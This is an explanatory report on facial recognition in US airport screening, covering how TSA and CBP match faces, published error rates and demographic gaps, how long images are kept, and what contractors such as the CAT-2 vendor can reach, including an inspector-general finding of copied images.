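# Facial recognition in airport screening: vendor data handling, passenger notice and what inspector-general audits have found

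## How does an airport check a passenger's face, and who runs the system?

Facial recognition in airport screening uses cameras and matching software to confirm that a passenger is the person described in a travel document. Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) do this at US airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the checkpoints where officers screen departing passengers and their bags. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people arriving from abroad and tracks who leaves the country. Each agency typically handles more than two million travelers a day, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Facial Recognition* (2020), although CBP's figure includes seaports and land crossings.

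CBP adopted facial recognition to meet a requirement in immigration law. Starting in 1996, Congress passed a series of laws requiring a system to match arrivals with departures and identify overstays, foreign visitors who remain after their permission to stay expires. Since 2004 the law has also required biometric records, which are measurements of the body such as fingerprints. By the end of 2006 CBP could take fingerprints on arrival at every port of entry, but collecting biometrics at departure was harder. The agency tried handheld fingerprint readers, iris scanners and cameras. It chose cameras partly because they suited airports, seaports and land crossings, and partly because the government already had travelers' photographs. TSA began its own facial recognition trials in 2017, some of them jointly with CBP, hoping to catch more forged documents and move the line faster.

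Private companies supply the matching software and build and service much of the equipment, so their staff work on machines that hold passengers' photographs. In September 2026 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, reported that the vendor of TSA's checkpoint units had been able to copy license and passport images off them without TSA's knowledge (van der Velde, 2026, *TSA's face scan is two programs*). How a vendor could do this depends on which photographs each machine holds and who maintains it.

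### Templates, scores and thresholds

Face-matching software finds the face in each of two photographs and computes a face template from it, a string of numbers that represents the face's features. It then compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. Each vendor's software computes templates in its own way.

Two photographs of the same person produce slightly different templates because the lighting, angle, facial hair or age differs. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8. A passenger whose live photograph scores 0.91 against her passport photograph gets through. Another passenger, whose passport is nine years old, scores 0.74, and the system reports no match although the passport is his own. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would let him through, along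 with some impostors who look like the person in a stolen passport. Changing the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other, and how often each occurs in practice has to be measured separately.

Airports use this comparison in two ways. In one-to-one matching, the software compares the live photograph with the one on the passenger's document to test the identity the passenger claimed by presenting it. In one-to-many matching, the software compares the live photograph with a gallery, a stored set of photographs of many people, and identifies the passenger from the photograph with the highest score above the threshold. The passenger does not need to claim an identity first.

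A larger gallery makes an accidental match more likely. If a stranger's photograph has a probability *f* of passing the threshold by accident, a search through *N* strangers' photographs produces at least one accidental match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. If *f* is one in 100,000, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of an accidental match is about 0.3 percent against the 300 people on one flight and nearly certain against a gallery of a million. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which would not hold if look-alike siblings were on the same flight. An operator could compensate for a larger gallery by raising the threshold, but the system would then wrongly reject more passengers whose photographs are in the gallery.

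The type of check also matters for privacy. A one-to-one check can work with only the passenger and the passport, but a one-to-many check requires someone to first collect photographs of everyone the system might have to recognize.

### The checkpoint podium

Passengers most often encounter a camera at the podium where a TSA officer checks identification, before the X-ray belts. The camera is part of a CAT-2 unit, the second generation of TSA's Credential Authentication Technology. The first generation read the document, checked it for signs of forgery, confirmed that the holder had a ticket and showed the officer which type of screening the traveler should get. The officer then compared the traveler's face with the photograph by eye. CAT-2 performs the same checks and adds a camera, as TSA (2024) explained when it brought the units to Portland, Oregon.

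The passenger or the officer usually puts a driver's license or passport into the reader, though some travelers present a digital ID on a phone instead. Inserting the document also turns on the camera, according to a January 2025 DHS report that van der Velde quotes. The unit checks whether the document is genuine and looks up the traveler's flight and their status in Secure Flight, the program TSA uses to check passengers' names against watch lists before they travel. Meanwhile, the camera photographs the passenger, and the software compares that photograph one-to-one with the one on the document. The officer sees the result and decides whether to let the person through.

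The officer uses the older method of inspecting the face and the document if the software finds no match or if the passenger declines the photograph, as TSA permits. Declining prevents only the live picture. The unit still reads the document and captures the information on it.

Idemia Identity and Security USA, the American arm of a French identity-technology company, supplies these units. In April 2023 TSA (2023) announced a contract with the company worth up to $128 million, which it expected to yield more than 1,500 new units. The contract is "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity," meaning that it sets a ceiling and lets the agency place orders over time. IDEMIA (2023) confirmed the award and the ceiling about a week later. TSA's announcement mentions no other company for the face-matching software, and Idemia develops such software itself.

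The contract also covers support services, so the company that sells TSA the machine helps to maintain it. Someone diagnosing a fault in a document reader may need to see the data it has read. The airline does little in this check beyond supplying the reservation data that the unit compares with the traveler.

In the spring of 2026, TSA installed e-gates, automatic barriers like those at airports abroad, at Charlotte Douglas International Airport in North Carolina. *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport* (Cudahy, 2026) described them as the agency's first. By September, digital identity checks were spreading in US air travel, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026), which listed biometric e-gates and wider acceptance of mobile driver's licenses among the signs.

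### The Touchless ID lane

Some passengers can now go through the ID check without showing a document. TSA PreCheck Touchless ID is a separate lane for members of PreCheck, TSA's program of lighter screening for travelers it has vetted in advance. Members must sign up for the lane through an airline. American Airlines' *TSA PreCheck® Touchless ID* lists the steps: joining the frequent-flyer program, adding a Known Traveler Number (the number that identifies a PreCheck member) and a valid passport to the account, and then opting in. At Delta Air Lines, a single opt-in covers later trips and also gives access to a bag-drop line that uses facial recognition.

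Before the trip, the government assembles a gallery from photographs it already holds, such as passport pictures. The airline puts a Touchless ID indicator on the passenger's mobile boarding pass, and the passenger follows signs to the dedicated lane, where a camera takes their picture. The Traveler Verification Service, a cloud system that CBP built for the border and TSA also uses for Touchless ID, compares the picture with the gallery. If it finds a match, the officer lets the passenger proceed. If not, the officer does the standard identity check, so TSA tells participants to carry a physical ID.

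The work is divided differently in this lane than at the podium. TSA staffs the lane, but another agency does the matching, and the airline handles enrollment. A passenger who types passport details into an airline profile gives them to a private company, under that company's terms, before any federal camera takes a photo.

### The border

CBP checks faces at two points on an international trip, and preparation for both starts before the plane leaves. Airlines must send the government a manifest, a list of everyone on board. The Traveler Verification Service searches DHS databases for photographs of the people listed and computes a template from each photograph. The photographs may come from US passports and visas, earlier border inspections, or other dealings with DHS. The resulting gallery covers only the expected travelers, which keeps *N* small. GAO, which describes this procedure in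 its audit, notes that the service can also make a one-to-one comparison with the photograph in a passport when CBP has no manifest or no picture of the traveler on file.

On arrival, the passenger looks into a camera at a CBP officer's station. The service compares the live photograph with the gallery and returns an identity, so the officer doesn't have to establish it from the passport. The officer must still make the legal decision whether to admit the person to the country. Some airports use a version that CBP calls Enhanced Passenger Processing, which photographs travelers earlier, as they walk into the inspection area. AAA, the motoring and travel club, says this version is in use at more than 20 airports, including Phoenix, Denver and Los Angeles. The ordinary arrival check, Simplified Arrival, was operating at every US international airport by January 2025, according to the trade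 news site ID Tech's summary of a DHS report.

At departure, airline staff normally check passports at the gate, rather than CBP officers. Where an airline or airport has joined CBP's program, a camera at the boarding gate takes the passenger's picture and sends it to the Traveler Verification Service, which looks for a match among the people booked on that flight. If the service finds a match, the passenger can board and CBP can confirm the departure; otherwise, the gate agent checks the passport by hand. GAO reported that about 300,000 international travelers leave the United States by air on an average day, so having federal officers check them all would require a large staff.

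The airlines and airports that operate these gate cameras are CBP's partners, not its contractors, so CBP cannot rely on a purchase contract to govern what they do. Delta has been a partner since 2016. NEC, a Japanese technology company, reportedly supplies the matching algorithm, which runs inside a government cloud service. Idemia, by contrast, provides and helps maintain thousands of machines that passengers put their documents into.

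The rules on opting out also differ at the border. US citizens may ask for a manual check instead of a photograph. A federal rule in force since December 26, 2025 allows DHS to require a photograph from everyone else.

CBP wants to make the face check even faster. Kimery (2026) reported in September, in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, that the agency was looking for equipment that photographs people while they are moving. The equipment is meant for members of Global Entry, a CBP program that speeds up arrival for travelers approved in advance. Members currently have to stop and line themselves up with a camera.

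### How many airports

Published counts of TSA's cameras vary widely, mostly because they measure different things, or the same thing in different months.

In April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 CAT-2 units matching faces at podiums in more than 250 airports, or about eight units per airport, and it planned to reach more than 400 airports. The counts come from *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, as van der Velde quotes it. Eight months earlier, IDEMIA (2024) had reported CAT-2 at approximately 160 airports in a sales brochure and said it expected more than 220 by the spring, which is roughly consistent with the later count.

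TSA's undated fact sheet now lists approximately 350 airports, but it may count every airport with a CAT-2 unit, whereas the board's staff counted units with face matching switched on. Some of the rise from 250 to 350 is probably real growth, given how fast TSA was installing the machines, but it is unclear from the two numbers how much.

SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Rolls Out Facial Recognition at 84 Airports, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2025) attributed its total of 84 airports to TSA. It was published on May 22, 2025, two weeks after the date on the board's staff report, but Idemia had already claimed nearly twice as many airports in a brochure the previous summer. The figure of 84 was probably out of date.

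Touchless ID is the smaller program, and its growth is easier to trace, though sources disagree about when it began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces it to 2021, when TSA and Delta tried a first version in Atlanta, while Aviation Week's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports* dates the pilot to the summer of 2025. The board's staff counted 10 airports in spring 2025, and a list TSA published that year also names 10 airports, served by Delta, United and Alaska. Aviation Week reported 15 airports in mid-January 2026, when TSA announced 50 more, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported 22 by the end of that month. TSA gave priority to cities hosting World Cup matches. By April, the travel site The Points Guy reported that the rollout was finished at more than 60 airports, and TSA's page now lists 65.

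Van der Velde found that a traveler-rights guide from September 2026 applied that number to the wrong program, stating that CAT-2 units were in use at 65 airports. The error understates the reach of the podium camera, which photographs people who never signed up for any program, by a factor of about five.

### The auditors

Most of what the public knows about how these systems behave, as opposed to how the agencies describe them, comes from three bodies. All three can recommend changes to TSA and CBP but cannot require them. The DHS inspector general can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. GAO audits agencies for Congress and can go to court to obtain records an agency withholds. Its recommendations go to committees that also write the agencies' budgets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress set up to review counterterrorism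 programs, has a right to see agency records but must ask the Attorney General to subpoena anyone outside the government. Its 2025 publication on TSA is a staff report that lists a single board member, Beth Williams.

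## How accurate is the matching, and does it catch impostors?

Face-matching software can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or match photographs of two different people (a false positive). A false negative makes an honest passenger wait while an officer checks them by hand, possibly with some suspicion. A false positive at the podium helps an impostor, which puts the other people on the plane at risk, as well as the document's owner if the document was stolen. In one-to-many matching, a false positive can also harm an honest passenger, whom the system may record as somebody else in the gallery.

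The main outside source of error rates for TSA's systems is the May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board opened its review in 2019 but later had too few members to vote, so its staff issued the report, and the findings don't have the authority of a board vote. The table gives the staff's error rates and what they would mean for a million honest passengers.

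| Type of matching | False positives | False negatives | Honest passengers rejected, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.001% or less | under 1% | fewer than 10,000 |
| One-to-many | 0.3% | 0.07% to 4.4% | 700 to 44,000 |

More than two million people a day go through TSA's checkpoints, so a false-negative rate of half a percent at every podium would mean more than 10,000 manual checks a day. The range for one-to-many matching is so wide that it is hard to predict how often Touchless ID passengers would need to take out an ID. It would be about one passenger in 1,400 at the low end and about one in 23 at the high end.

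The false-positive rate for one-to-many matching is at least 300 times the rate for one-to-one matching. Comparing each face with a gallery of photos instead of a single photo could explain much of that gap, but the two rates may also come from different software and thresholds, so the ratio isn't a reliable measure of gallery size.

### Laboratories, mock checkpoints and airports

An error rate means little unless you know how testers measured it. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024) distinguishes three methods. Technology testing evaluates a component, such as the matching algorithm, in a laboratory. Scenario testing uses volunteers in a mock-up of the real setting. Operational testing examines the complete system where it is in use.

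The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tests face-matching algorithms by running them on large sets of stored photographs. This lets it make millions of comparisons, enough to measure false positives that occur only once in 100,000 comparisons. But because the photographs have already been taken, the tests don't account for the checkpoint camera or for passengers who look away from it.

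DHS's Science and Technology Directorate, the department's research arm, ran scenario tests of TSA's equipment with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), which describes the report DHS published that January. The CAT-2 camera captured a usable face image more than 99 percent of the time, and the software matched faces to documents more than 99 percent of the time. The identity check took 23 seconds on average. Unlike NIST's tests, these included the camera and the person using it, but volunteers at a mock checkpoint aren't under the time pressure of catching a flight.

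There is much less evidence from airports. GAO found that laboratory accuracy had improved, particularly for faces, but that researchers had studied real-world performance "much less extensively," partly because meaningful samples across demographic groups were hard to get. TSA and DHS officials told Nextgov in early 2024 that they did limited field testing of CAT-2. For these tests, TSA can set the units to log data that they would not otherwise keep. Even with a log, testers can't be certain who each passenger really is, as they can with volunteers.

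### Departure gates in 2017

Face matching can confirm a smaller share of passengers in airports than the algorithm's score suggests. *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), the DHS inspector general's first detailed look at face matching in airports, covers a CBP trial at departure gates in nine airports. From August to December 2017, the Traveler Verification Service matched 98 percent of the passengers who had both a gate photograph and a gallery photograph. But it confirmed the identities of only 85 percent of all passengers in the trial, and the monthly figure fell from 87.3 percent in August to 82.7 percent in December.

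Most of the passengers who went unmatched in December were ones the cameras failed to photograph, nearly 15 percent of all passengers. CBP could find a gallery picture for about 99 percent of travelers, and the software matched 98.1 percent of those it could compare. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.99 and 0.981 gives about 0.826, very close to the reported overall match rate of 82.7 percent.

The cameras relied on airport wireless networks, which slowed when crowds of passengers went online. At Dulles, near Washington, auditors watched staff reboot one camera five times during a single boarding, while more than 40 passengers boarded without a face check. In Atlanta, an airline stopped the matching early to avoid a delay, and about 120 people boarded without being matched. CBP officers also had enforcement duties that took priority over the cameras, and in December they could not process 18 flights.

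CBP reported a false positive rate of 0.03 percent and a false negative rate of 0.5 percent that month, and the auditors reproduced both figures from CBP's data. The figures cover only passengers aged 14 to 79, and CBP had not set a target for either rate beforehand. CBP staff were still adjusting the algorithm when the auditors finished their fieldwork.

These numbers are nine years old and describe a trial that CBP staffed itself, so they are a poor guide to today's match rates. Problems with capturing photographs continued after the trial, however. GAO later found that CBP had no alert for when a gate fell below its requirements, including photographing 97 percent of passengers, as HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reported. CBP instead reviewed two randomly chosen flights per airport per week, so a camera could perform badly for days before anyone saw the figures.

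### Differences between groups

The privacy board's staff reported that TSA's matching performed equally well across demographic groups. Four months earlier, DHS had published results in which Black volunteers had the lowest match rate, 98 percent, in one of its tests. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the DHS testing could not reliably detect such a small difference between groups.

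News outlets differ on which equipment produced the 98 percent figure. The government technology outlet MeriTalk attributes it to CAT-2 and gives a rate of more than 99 percent for white volunteers on the same machine. Nextgov also lists it among TSA's results, but says CAT-2's performance did not vary significantly by race or skin tone. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* describes CAT-2's performance as uniform across groups and quotes a DHS passage reporting small differences by race, skin tone and age in some of CBP's uses.

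According to the same passage, DHS had designed this round of testing to reliably detect only differences of 5 percent or more, so it could not tell whether smaller ones were real. In a hypothetical group of 400 volunteers, a match rate of 98 percent would mean eight failures and a rate of 99 percent would mean four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The differences could also be early evidence of a real gap. If the true match rates were 98 percent for Black passengers and 99 percent for white passengers, Black passengers would have to go through the manual check twice as often, at 20,000 people per million compared with 10,000. The DHS results are good evidence against a large gap in matching but weak evidence that there is no gap, so they don't support a claim of "equal performance."

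Touchless ID detected faces measurably less often in some demographic groups than in others. Before matching, its software checks whether the picture contains a face, and in DHS tests of the prototype this step worked only 93 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 88 to 97 percent depending on skin tone, race, gender and age, according to Biometric Update, and MeriTalk reported less success for volunteers with darker skin. Matching itself still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. Readers can therefore learn little from a published matching rate about passengers whose faces the camera never detects. TSA added a manual way to take the photograph, which DHS said added two or three seconds, and planned to test new detection software later in 2025.

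Accuracy can also vary by age. In the DHS tests, CBP's Global Entry portals matched 97 percent of volunteers aged 18 to 30 and more than 99 percent of other age groups, MeriTalk reported. The gap was wider in the 2017 trial, where passengers under 29 were about 18 percent of travelers but 36 percent of those the software failed to match. They were roughly two and a half times as likely to go unmatched as everyone else. People over 70 did about as badly. CBP attributed this partly to the age of the photographs in the gallery.

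Nationality had an even larger effect. According to DHS OIG, US citizens were up to six times as likely as foreigners to be rejected, largely because the government held fewer photographs of them.

These are all differences in how often the system recognizes people correctly. False positive rates can also differ between groups. If the software confused members of one group with each other more often, an impostor from that group would have a better chance of passing with a borrowed passport. Honest passengers would not notice this, and match rates for volunteers who give their true identities do not measure it.

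### The impostor who looks like the photograph

A false-positive rate can understate how often impostors would get through. Laboratories commonly estimate the rate by comparing photographs of different people, most of whom look nothing like each other. Someone who wants to travel on another person's passport will try to find one with a similar face, or borrow a brother's. A rate of 0.001 percent therefore means that the podium would stop 99,999 out of 100,000 impostors only if they picked their documents at random.

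An impostor who can choose among many stolen passports has a better chance of passing, even without a family resemblance to any of the owners. Suppose there are 1,000 passports, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of passing. The chance that at least one would pass is about 1 percent, a thousand times the laboratory rate. The impostor would have to know which one, but could get some idea by running the photographs through commercial face-matching software. A supplier who chose passports by the buyer's age, sex and appearance would improve the odds further, but only tests with look-alikes can measure by how much.

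One-to-one matching cannot detect a forged document that carries the impostor's own photograph. The live picture and the printed one show the same person, so the software correctly reports a match. Stopping the impostor then depends on CAT-2's check for signs of forgery and its search for the name in TSA's flight records. One-to-many matching has an advantage here because it uses photographs the government already holds, which a forger can't replace by printing a new card.

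When the software does reject an impostor, an officer makes the final decision. If ten of a million passengers were impostors, and the software rejected all ten along with 1 percent of honest passengers, officers would see about 10,000 rejections, of which only one in a thousand would involve an impostor. They would have good reason to expect each rejection to be a mistake, and they would check it by comparing the face and photograph themselves. NIST officials told GAO that human accuracy in recognizing faces varies and is demographically biased. The software could still help a good deal, because officers can give each person more attention when they have to examine 10,000 people closely than when they have to compare all million by eye.

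TSA could not show whether facial recognition helps catch impostors. The privacy board's staff found that the agency had no count of impostors its system had caught or missed. TSA introduced the cameras partly to detect people traveling under false identities, so one of the program's main benefits is unmeasured.

CBP has more results, but they do not provide a detection rate either. In January 2018 an officer at Dulles identified a Ghanaian national trying to enter the country on a fraudulent US passport, and DHS OIG used the case to illustrate the technology's value. A later inspector general's audit examined all 51.1 million arrivals that CBP processed with face matching between May 2019 and September 2021. HSToday reported that officers sent about 23,000 travelers aged 14 or older for further inspection because their photographs did not match their documents, and that the auditors found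 CBP had followed its procedures. About one traveler in 2,200 was referred. Some may have been impostors and others may have had old photographs, so the referrals are not a count of impostors caught.

An impostor who gets through appears in operational records as a successful match, so those records can't show how many impostors the system misses. Estimating that number requires testers whose real identities are known in advance. Covert testing is one way to do this, and the inspector general covertly tested TSA's checkpoints in 2026.

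## Where do the images go, and how long are they kept?

An identity check can produce five kinds of data: the live photograph, the reference photograph, the face templates that software computes from them, biographic details such as name and date of birth, and a record of whether the faces matched. TSA and CBP store these in several systems with different deletion rules. How long they keep a photograph depends mainly on which camera took it and, at the border, on the passenger's citizenship.

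### At the podium

Federal agencies need approval from the National Archives before they destroy records, so the deletion rule is in a records schedule. TSA's is the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, which the Archives approved in February 2023. It requires TSA to destroy the live and reference photographs and the biographic details on a CAT-2 unit as soon as the identity check is complete. An average check takes less than half a minute, so in ordinary use the photographs should be deleted almost immediately.

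The schedule is less clear about the other data. It doesn't mention templates, although its definition of biometric data (physical characteristics that a machine can use to recognize someone) seems broad enough to include them. It also doesn't list the image of the whole document as a separate item. Its examples of biographic details at the podium are name, date of birth and gender, but a driver's license also shows an address and a license number. TSA may well apply the same rule to the entire scan, but the wording leaves this unclear. This also affects passengers who decline the photograph, because the unit still reads their documents.

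The match record may be kept longer than the photographs. The schedule leaves "transactional" computer data to a government-wide schedule for technology records, without defining the term. The data could be as little as a count of successful matches, with no names.

TSA says it cannot look up who went through a checkpoint. ABC13 Houston's *TSA says it doesn't store traveler information after security ID checks* (2026) describes a woman whose laptop disappeared at a Bush Intercontinental Airport checkpoint. Surveillance video appeared to show another traveler taking it, and she asked TSA to identify that person, who had been just behind her at the ID check. She said an officer told her there was no recorded data. A TSA spokesperson told the station that the system is not designed to create a record of who passes through.

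The episode suggests that checkpoint staff cannot retrieve an earlier passenger's details. It is weaker evidence that nothing remains on the machine, because the station did not report that anyone had examined the device. Other records of the same passengers do exist. Surveillance cameras record them separately from the ID check, and airline reservation data has its own retention schedule under Secure Flight.

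### Touchless ID

In the Touchless ID lane, photographs are kept longer, both on TSA's equipment and in CBP's Traveler Verification Service. CBP deletes all photographs from the service within 12 hours and makes no further use of them, according to the National Archives schedule. TSA must delete the photographs from its connecting equipment within 24 hours after the passenger's scheduled departure.

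A passenger photographed at 7 a.m. for a 9 a.m. flight could have her picture on TSA's equipment for 26 hours. The deletion deadline stays the same if the flight leaves late.

TSA keeps the biographic details for the same period. In this lane they also include the passport number, issuing country, and PreCheck enrollment information such as the Known Traveler Number. TSA says it keeps them because some passengers have to be screened again, either after a security incident or after leaving the secure area before their flight. That explains keeping the details until the plane leaves, and the extra day presumably allows for delays.

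TSA's Touchless ID page gives two different deletion times. According to the paragraph on privacy, TSA deletes the photo and personal data once it has verified the passenger's identity, but the FAQ gives the time as 24 hours after scheduled departure. The records schedule supports the longer period.

Deleting the checkpoint data doesn't affect the original reference photograph, which stays in the State Department's passport records or whichever government database it came from. The government can compute a new template from the original before the passenger's next trip.

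### The border

CBP's matching service stores the gallery as templates, without the source photographs. The templates are in a walled-off part of a commercial cloud that CBP administers, according to CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018), which the agency still cites in amended form. In an early trial in Atlanta in 2016, CBP instead loaded travelers' images onto a tablet at the gate and erased them after the flight.

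CBP says that nobody can reconstruct a face from these templates and that they work only with the algorithm of the vendor that made them. If so, a stolen template would be less useful than a stolen photograph, but a thief with the same vendor's software could still try to identify the person by comparing the template with photographs of known people.

The camera sends the live photograph to the service over an encrypted connection. Airlines and airports that operate the cameras must delete their copies immediately after sending them. CBP separates the photograph from the passenger's name by using a code that the airline or travel agent generates with the booking. But the code contains the record locator, the six-character reference that opens the reservation, so anyone who can see both the code and the airline's bookings could match the photograph to the name.

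CBP then handles the photograph according to the traveler's citizenship. It must destroy a US citizen's photograph once it has confirmed their citizenship, and no later than 12 hours afterward. CBP (2025) restated this limit in its October 2025 rule on biometric entry and exit. The 12 hours allow for a long system outage. CBP staff also review citizens' matches by hand to check the software, so an employee may see the photograph before it is deleted. CBP keeps the biographic record and a confirmation that the person crossed the border.

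The 12-hour limit does not cover every photograph of a US citizen. CBP sends photographs of citizens in its trusted-traveler programs to the department's biometric database under separate rules. It treats dual nationals who present a foreign passport as noncitizens unless they can prove US citizenship, and keeps their photographs under the rules for noncitizens. Permanent residents (green-card holders) also count as noncitizens.

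A noncitizen's photograph can pass through three systems:

- The matching service deletes it within 12 hours, as it does for citizens.
- The Automated Targeting System, which CBP uses to check travelers against its databases and targeting rules, holds it for up to 14 days. CBP uses this time to confirm identities, evaluate the technology and audit the system.
- IDENT, the DHS-wide biometric database, holds it for much longer. IDENT links each face to a name and a fingerprint number, along with the person's other recorded encounters with the department.

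Summaries often stop at the second system. Biometric Update, describing DHS's January 2025 report, gave the retention period for noncitizens' photographs as "often up to 14 days." This is correct for the targeting system but could easily be mistaken for the total time the photograph is kept.

IDENT is usually reported to keep images for 75 years. CBP's 2018 assessment does not give that number when it describes the transfer, and refers instead to IDENT's "full retention period" and a schedule that belongs to the office running the database. The 75-year figure is therefore less well documented than the 12-hour and 14-day limits, although the assessment makes clear that CBP intends to store the images long term. One purpose is to have a recent picture for later matching, so a photograph taken at a departure gate can become the reference photograph when the same visitor returns.

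### Data kept for testing

TSA says on its website that "in rare instances" it temporarily keeps photos and data to test how accurate its facial recognition technology is. It calls this "data collection mode" and limits each test to a particular time and place. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate evaluates the results. In June 2025 WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia, quoted a TSA announcement that CAT-2 images "are never stored," which is too strong given this exception.

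The website does not list what TSA collects in a test. Evaluators would need at least the two photographs and the software's decision to tell whether a rejection was a mistake. They would also need details such as age or sex to compare error rates between groups.

TSA's page also gives no maximum retention period. The agency promises to keep personal information only as long as the test requires, transfer it securely and then delete it. It refers readers to its privacy impact assessments for the procedures in each test. The records schedule doesn't set a maximum for test data either, because it puts that data under other schedules. The rule that TSA must destroy photographs when the check ends therefore doesn't apply to photographs of passengers taken during a test.

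TSA uses signs to tell passengers about a test, and says it posts them before collection begins. Anyone who declines keeps their place in line. A passenger who misses the sign would have no obvious way to know the unit was in a different mode, since the camera and document reader would look the same.

DHS has been building permanent tools for this sort of evaluation. In August, Wilkinson (2026) reported for the technology news site FedScoop that the department had created a Biometric Data Collection and Verification System to measure the performance of the biometric data it acquires and stores. TSA staff worked on it with the Science and Technology Directorate. Wilkinson's description does not establish that checkpoint photographs go into the system, but it shows that the department wants stored biometric data for testing.

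At the border, CBP can use noncitizens' photographs for testing on any day, without a special mode, because evaluation is one of the standing reasons for the 14-day retention period. In 2017, CBP also kept US citizens' photographs for up to 14 days, before it adopted a shorter limit for them.

### Three travelers on one day

Suppose three people are photographed at 8 a.m. on the same day, each for a flight scheduled to leave at 10 a.m. The first is a US citizen on a domestic flight who shows a driver's license at a podium. The second, also a citizen on a domestic flight, uses Touchless ID. The third is a French tourist flying home, whose airline photographs passengers at the gate with a camera connected to CBP's service. Boarding two hours early is unrealistic, but using the same times makes it easier to compare how long each photo is kept. No test is under way, and all the equipment works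 as the agencies describe.

| Time since photograph | Citizen at the podium | Touchless ID user | Tourist at the departure gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | No photographs or biographic details on the CAT-2 unit | Photograph and passport details on TSA's equipment; photograph possibly still in CBP's matching service | Photograph in CBP's systems, possibly including the matching service |
| One day | No change | Photograph gone from the matching service; TSA may hold its copy and the passport details for two more hours | Photograph gone from the matching service, but still in the targeting system and IDENT |
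| One month | No change | No checkpoint photograph or passport details at TSA; original passport photograph still in government files | Photograph gone from the targeting system, but still in IDENT; departure record at CBP |
| Ten years | No change | No change at TSA | Photograph still in IDENT, if the reported 75 years is right |

The table leaves out reservation data, which the airline holds for all three travelers whether or not a camera photographed them. It also leaves out the tourist's earlier trip through the TSA checkpoint. If a CAT-2 unit checked the passport there, it should have deleted its photograph of the tourist within seconds, and the picture in IDENT would come only from the gate.

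If the tourist were a US citizen traveling on a US passport, CBP would have to destroy the gate photograph by about 8 p.m. that day. A month later, only the record of the departure would remain.

### Copies made during repairs

All these retention periods depend on the equipment working normally. At the podium, completing the identity check triggers deletion. If a unit crashes halfway through a scan, the check may never finish, and what happens to the data then depends on how the manufacturer designed the software to recover.

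A technician may also have a good reason to keep the data. If a document reader keeps rejecting genuine licenses from one state, an obvious way to find the fault is to save some of the failed scans and run them through the software again. The technician might turn on a diagnostic log, copy the unit's drive to a laptop or send images to an engineer elsewhere. The unit could then delete its own files on time, as TSA promises, while copies remained on other machines.

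TSA could insist that such copies are still government records and that the technician must destroy them. To enforce this, it would have to know that the copies existed, which would require a log of everything that leaves the unit or a technical block on copying. TSA can already have these units retain passenger data in testing mode, so immediate deletion is an operating choice rather than a physical limit of the equipment. No deletion routine on the unit could have removed the images that the inspector general says TSA's vendor copied without the agency's knowledge.

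## What can contractors and airlines reach, and who checks them?

Repair is one of several ordinary ways companies reach passenger data. The table lists six, with the reason for each and a control an agency can impose. It does not show which controls TSA or CBP uses.

| Route | Why the company needs access | Control that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site repair | A technician has to open the unit, replace parts and test it | Encrypted storage and blocked ports |
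| Remote support | An engineer can fix a fault without traveling to the airport | A connection that agency staff open for one job and record |
| Diagnostic files | Logs and failed scans show what went wrong | Logs without passenger data, and agency approval for any exception |
| Software development | Programmers need something to test new versions on | Artificial faces and specimen documents |
| Performance tuning | Engineers need real results to adjust cameras and thresholds | Analysis on the agency's computers, so that only totals leave |
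| Airline-owned cameras | The airline must take a photograph before it can send it to CBP | Immediate deletion, with inspections of the equipment |

Idemia does most of this work at the TSA podium. Its CAT-2 contract covers design, manufacture, installation, maintenance, engineering support, upgrades and cybersecurity for the fleet, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. Idemia therefore has some part in securing the machines it builds and repairs.

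TSA signed the contract for the first generation of these units, *Credential Authentication Technology (CAT)* (2014), with MorphoTrust USA, which later became part of Idemia. The contract covered programmers, engineers and maintenance technicians, who could work at the company's premises as well as at airports. TSA would cut the price of the units by 5 percent if their average downtime exceeded 15 hours, and by 10 percent if it exceeded 18. Those deductions give the company a good reason to use whatever data will diagnose a fault fastest, including passengers' scans.

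### The rules for vendors

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal law on personal records, an agency that hires a company to operate a "system of records" for it must apply the Act's requirements to that system. The company's employees then face the same criminal penalties as government staff, including a fine of up to $5,000 for willfully disclosing protected records.

The Privacy Act defines a system of records as a group of records that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. TSA says CAT-2 units delete their data after each check and cannot be used to look anyone up. If so, the units may fall outside that definition, and a company that repairs them is probably not "operating" a system of records. The Act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents.

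The DHS *Handbook for Safeguarding Sensitive PII* (personally identifiable information) applies to contractors as well as employees. Under it, they are to look at sensitive data only when their work requires it, encrypt it when sending it outside the department, keep it off personal devices and report any loss. A separate handbook, which accompanies Policy Directive 4300A, covers system security, including who may log in and how staff should respond to an incident.

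Such handbooks bind a company mainly through its contract. DHS's *Safeguarding of controlled unclassified information* (2023) contains the current contract language, which requires contractors to follow the DHS policies in effect when they won the contract. A stricter handbook issued later would not automatically apply under that provision.

"Controlled unclassified information" is information that is not secret but that a law or policy requires the government to protect. The clause names driver's license numbers and biometric identifiers as sensitive even when nothing else accompanies them. Its main duties are:

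- The company may not use or redistribute the information except as the contract specifies.
- It must report any known or suspected incident involving personal information within one hour of discovering it.
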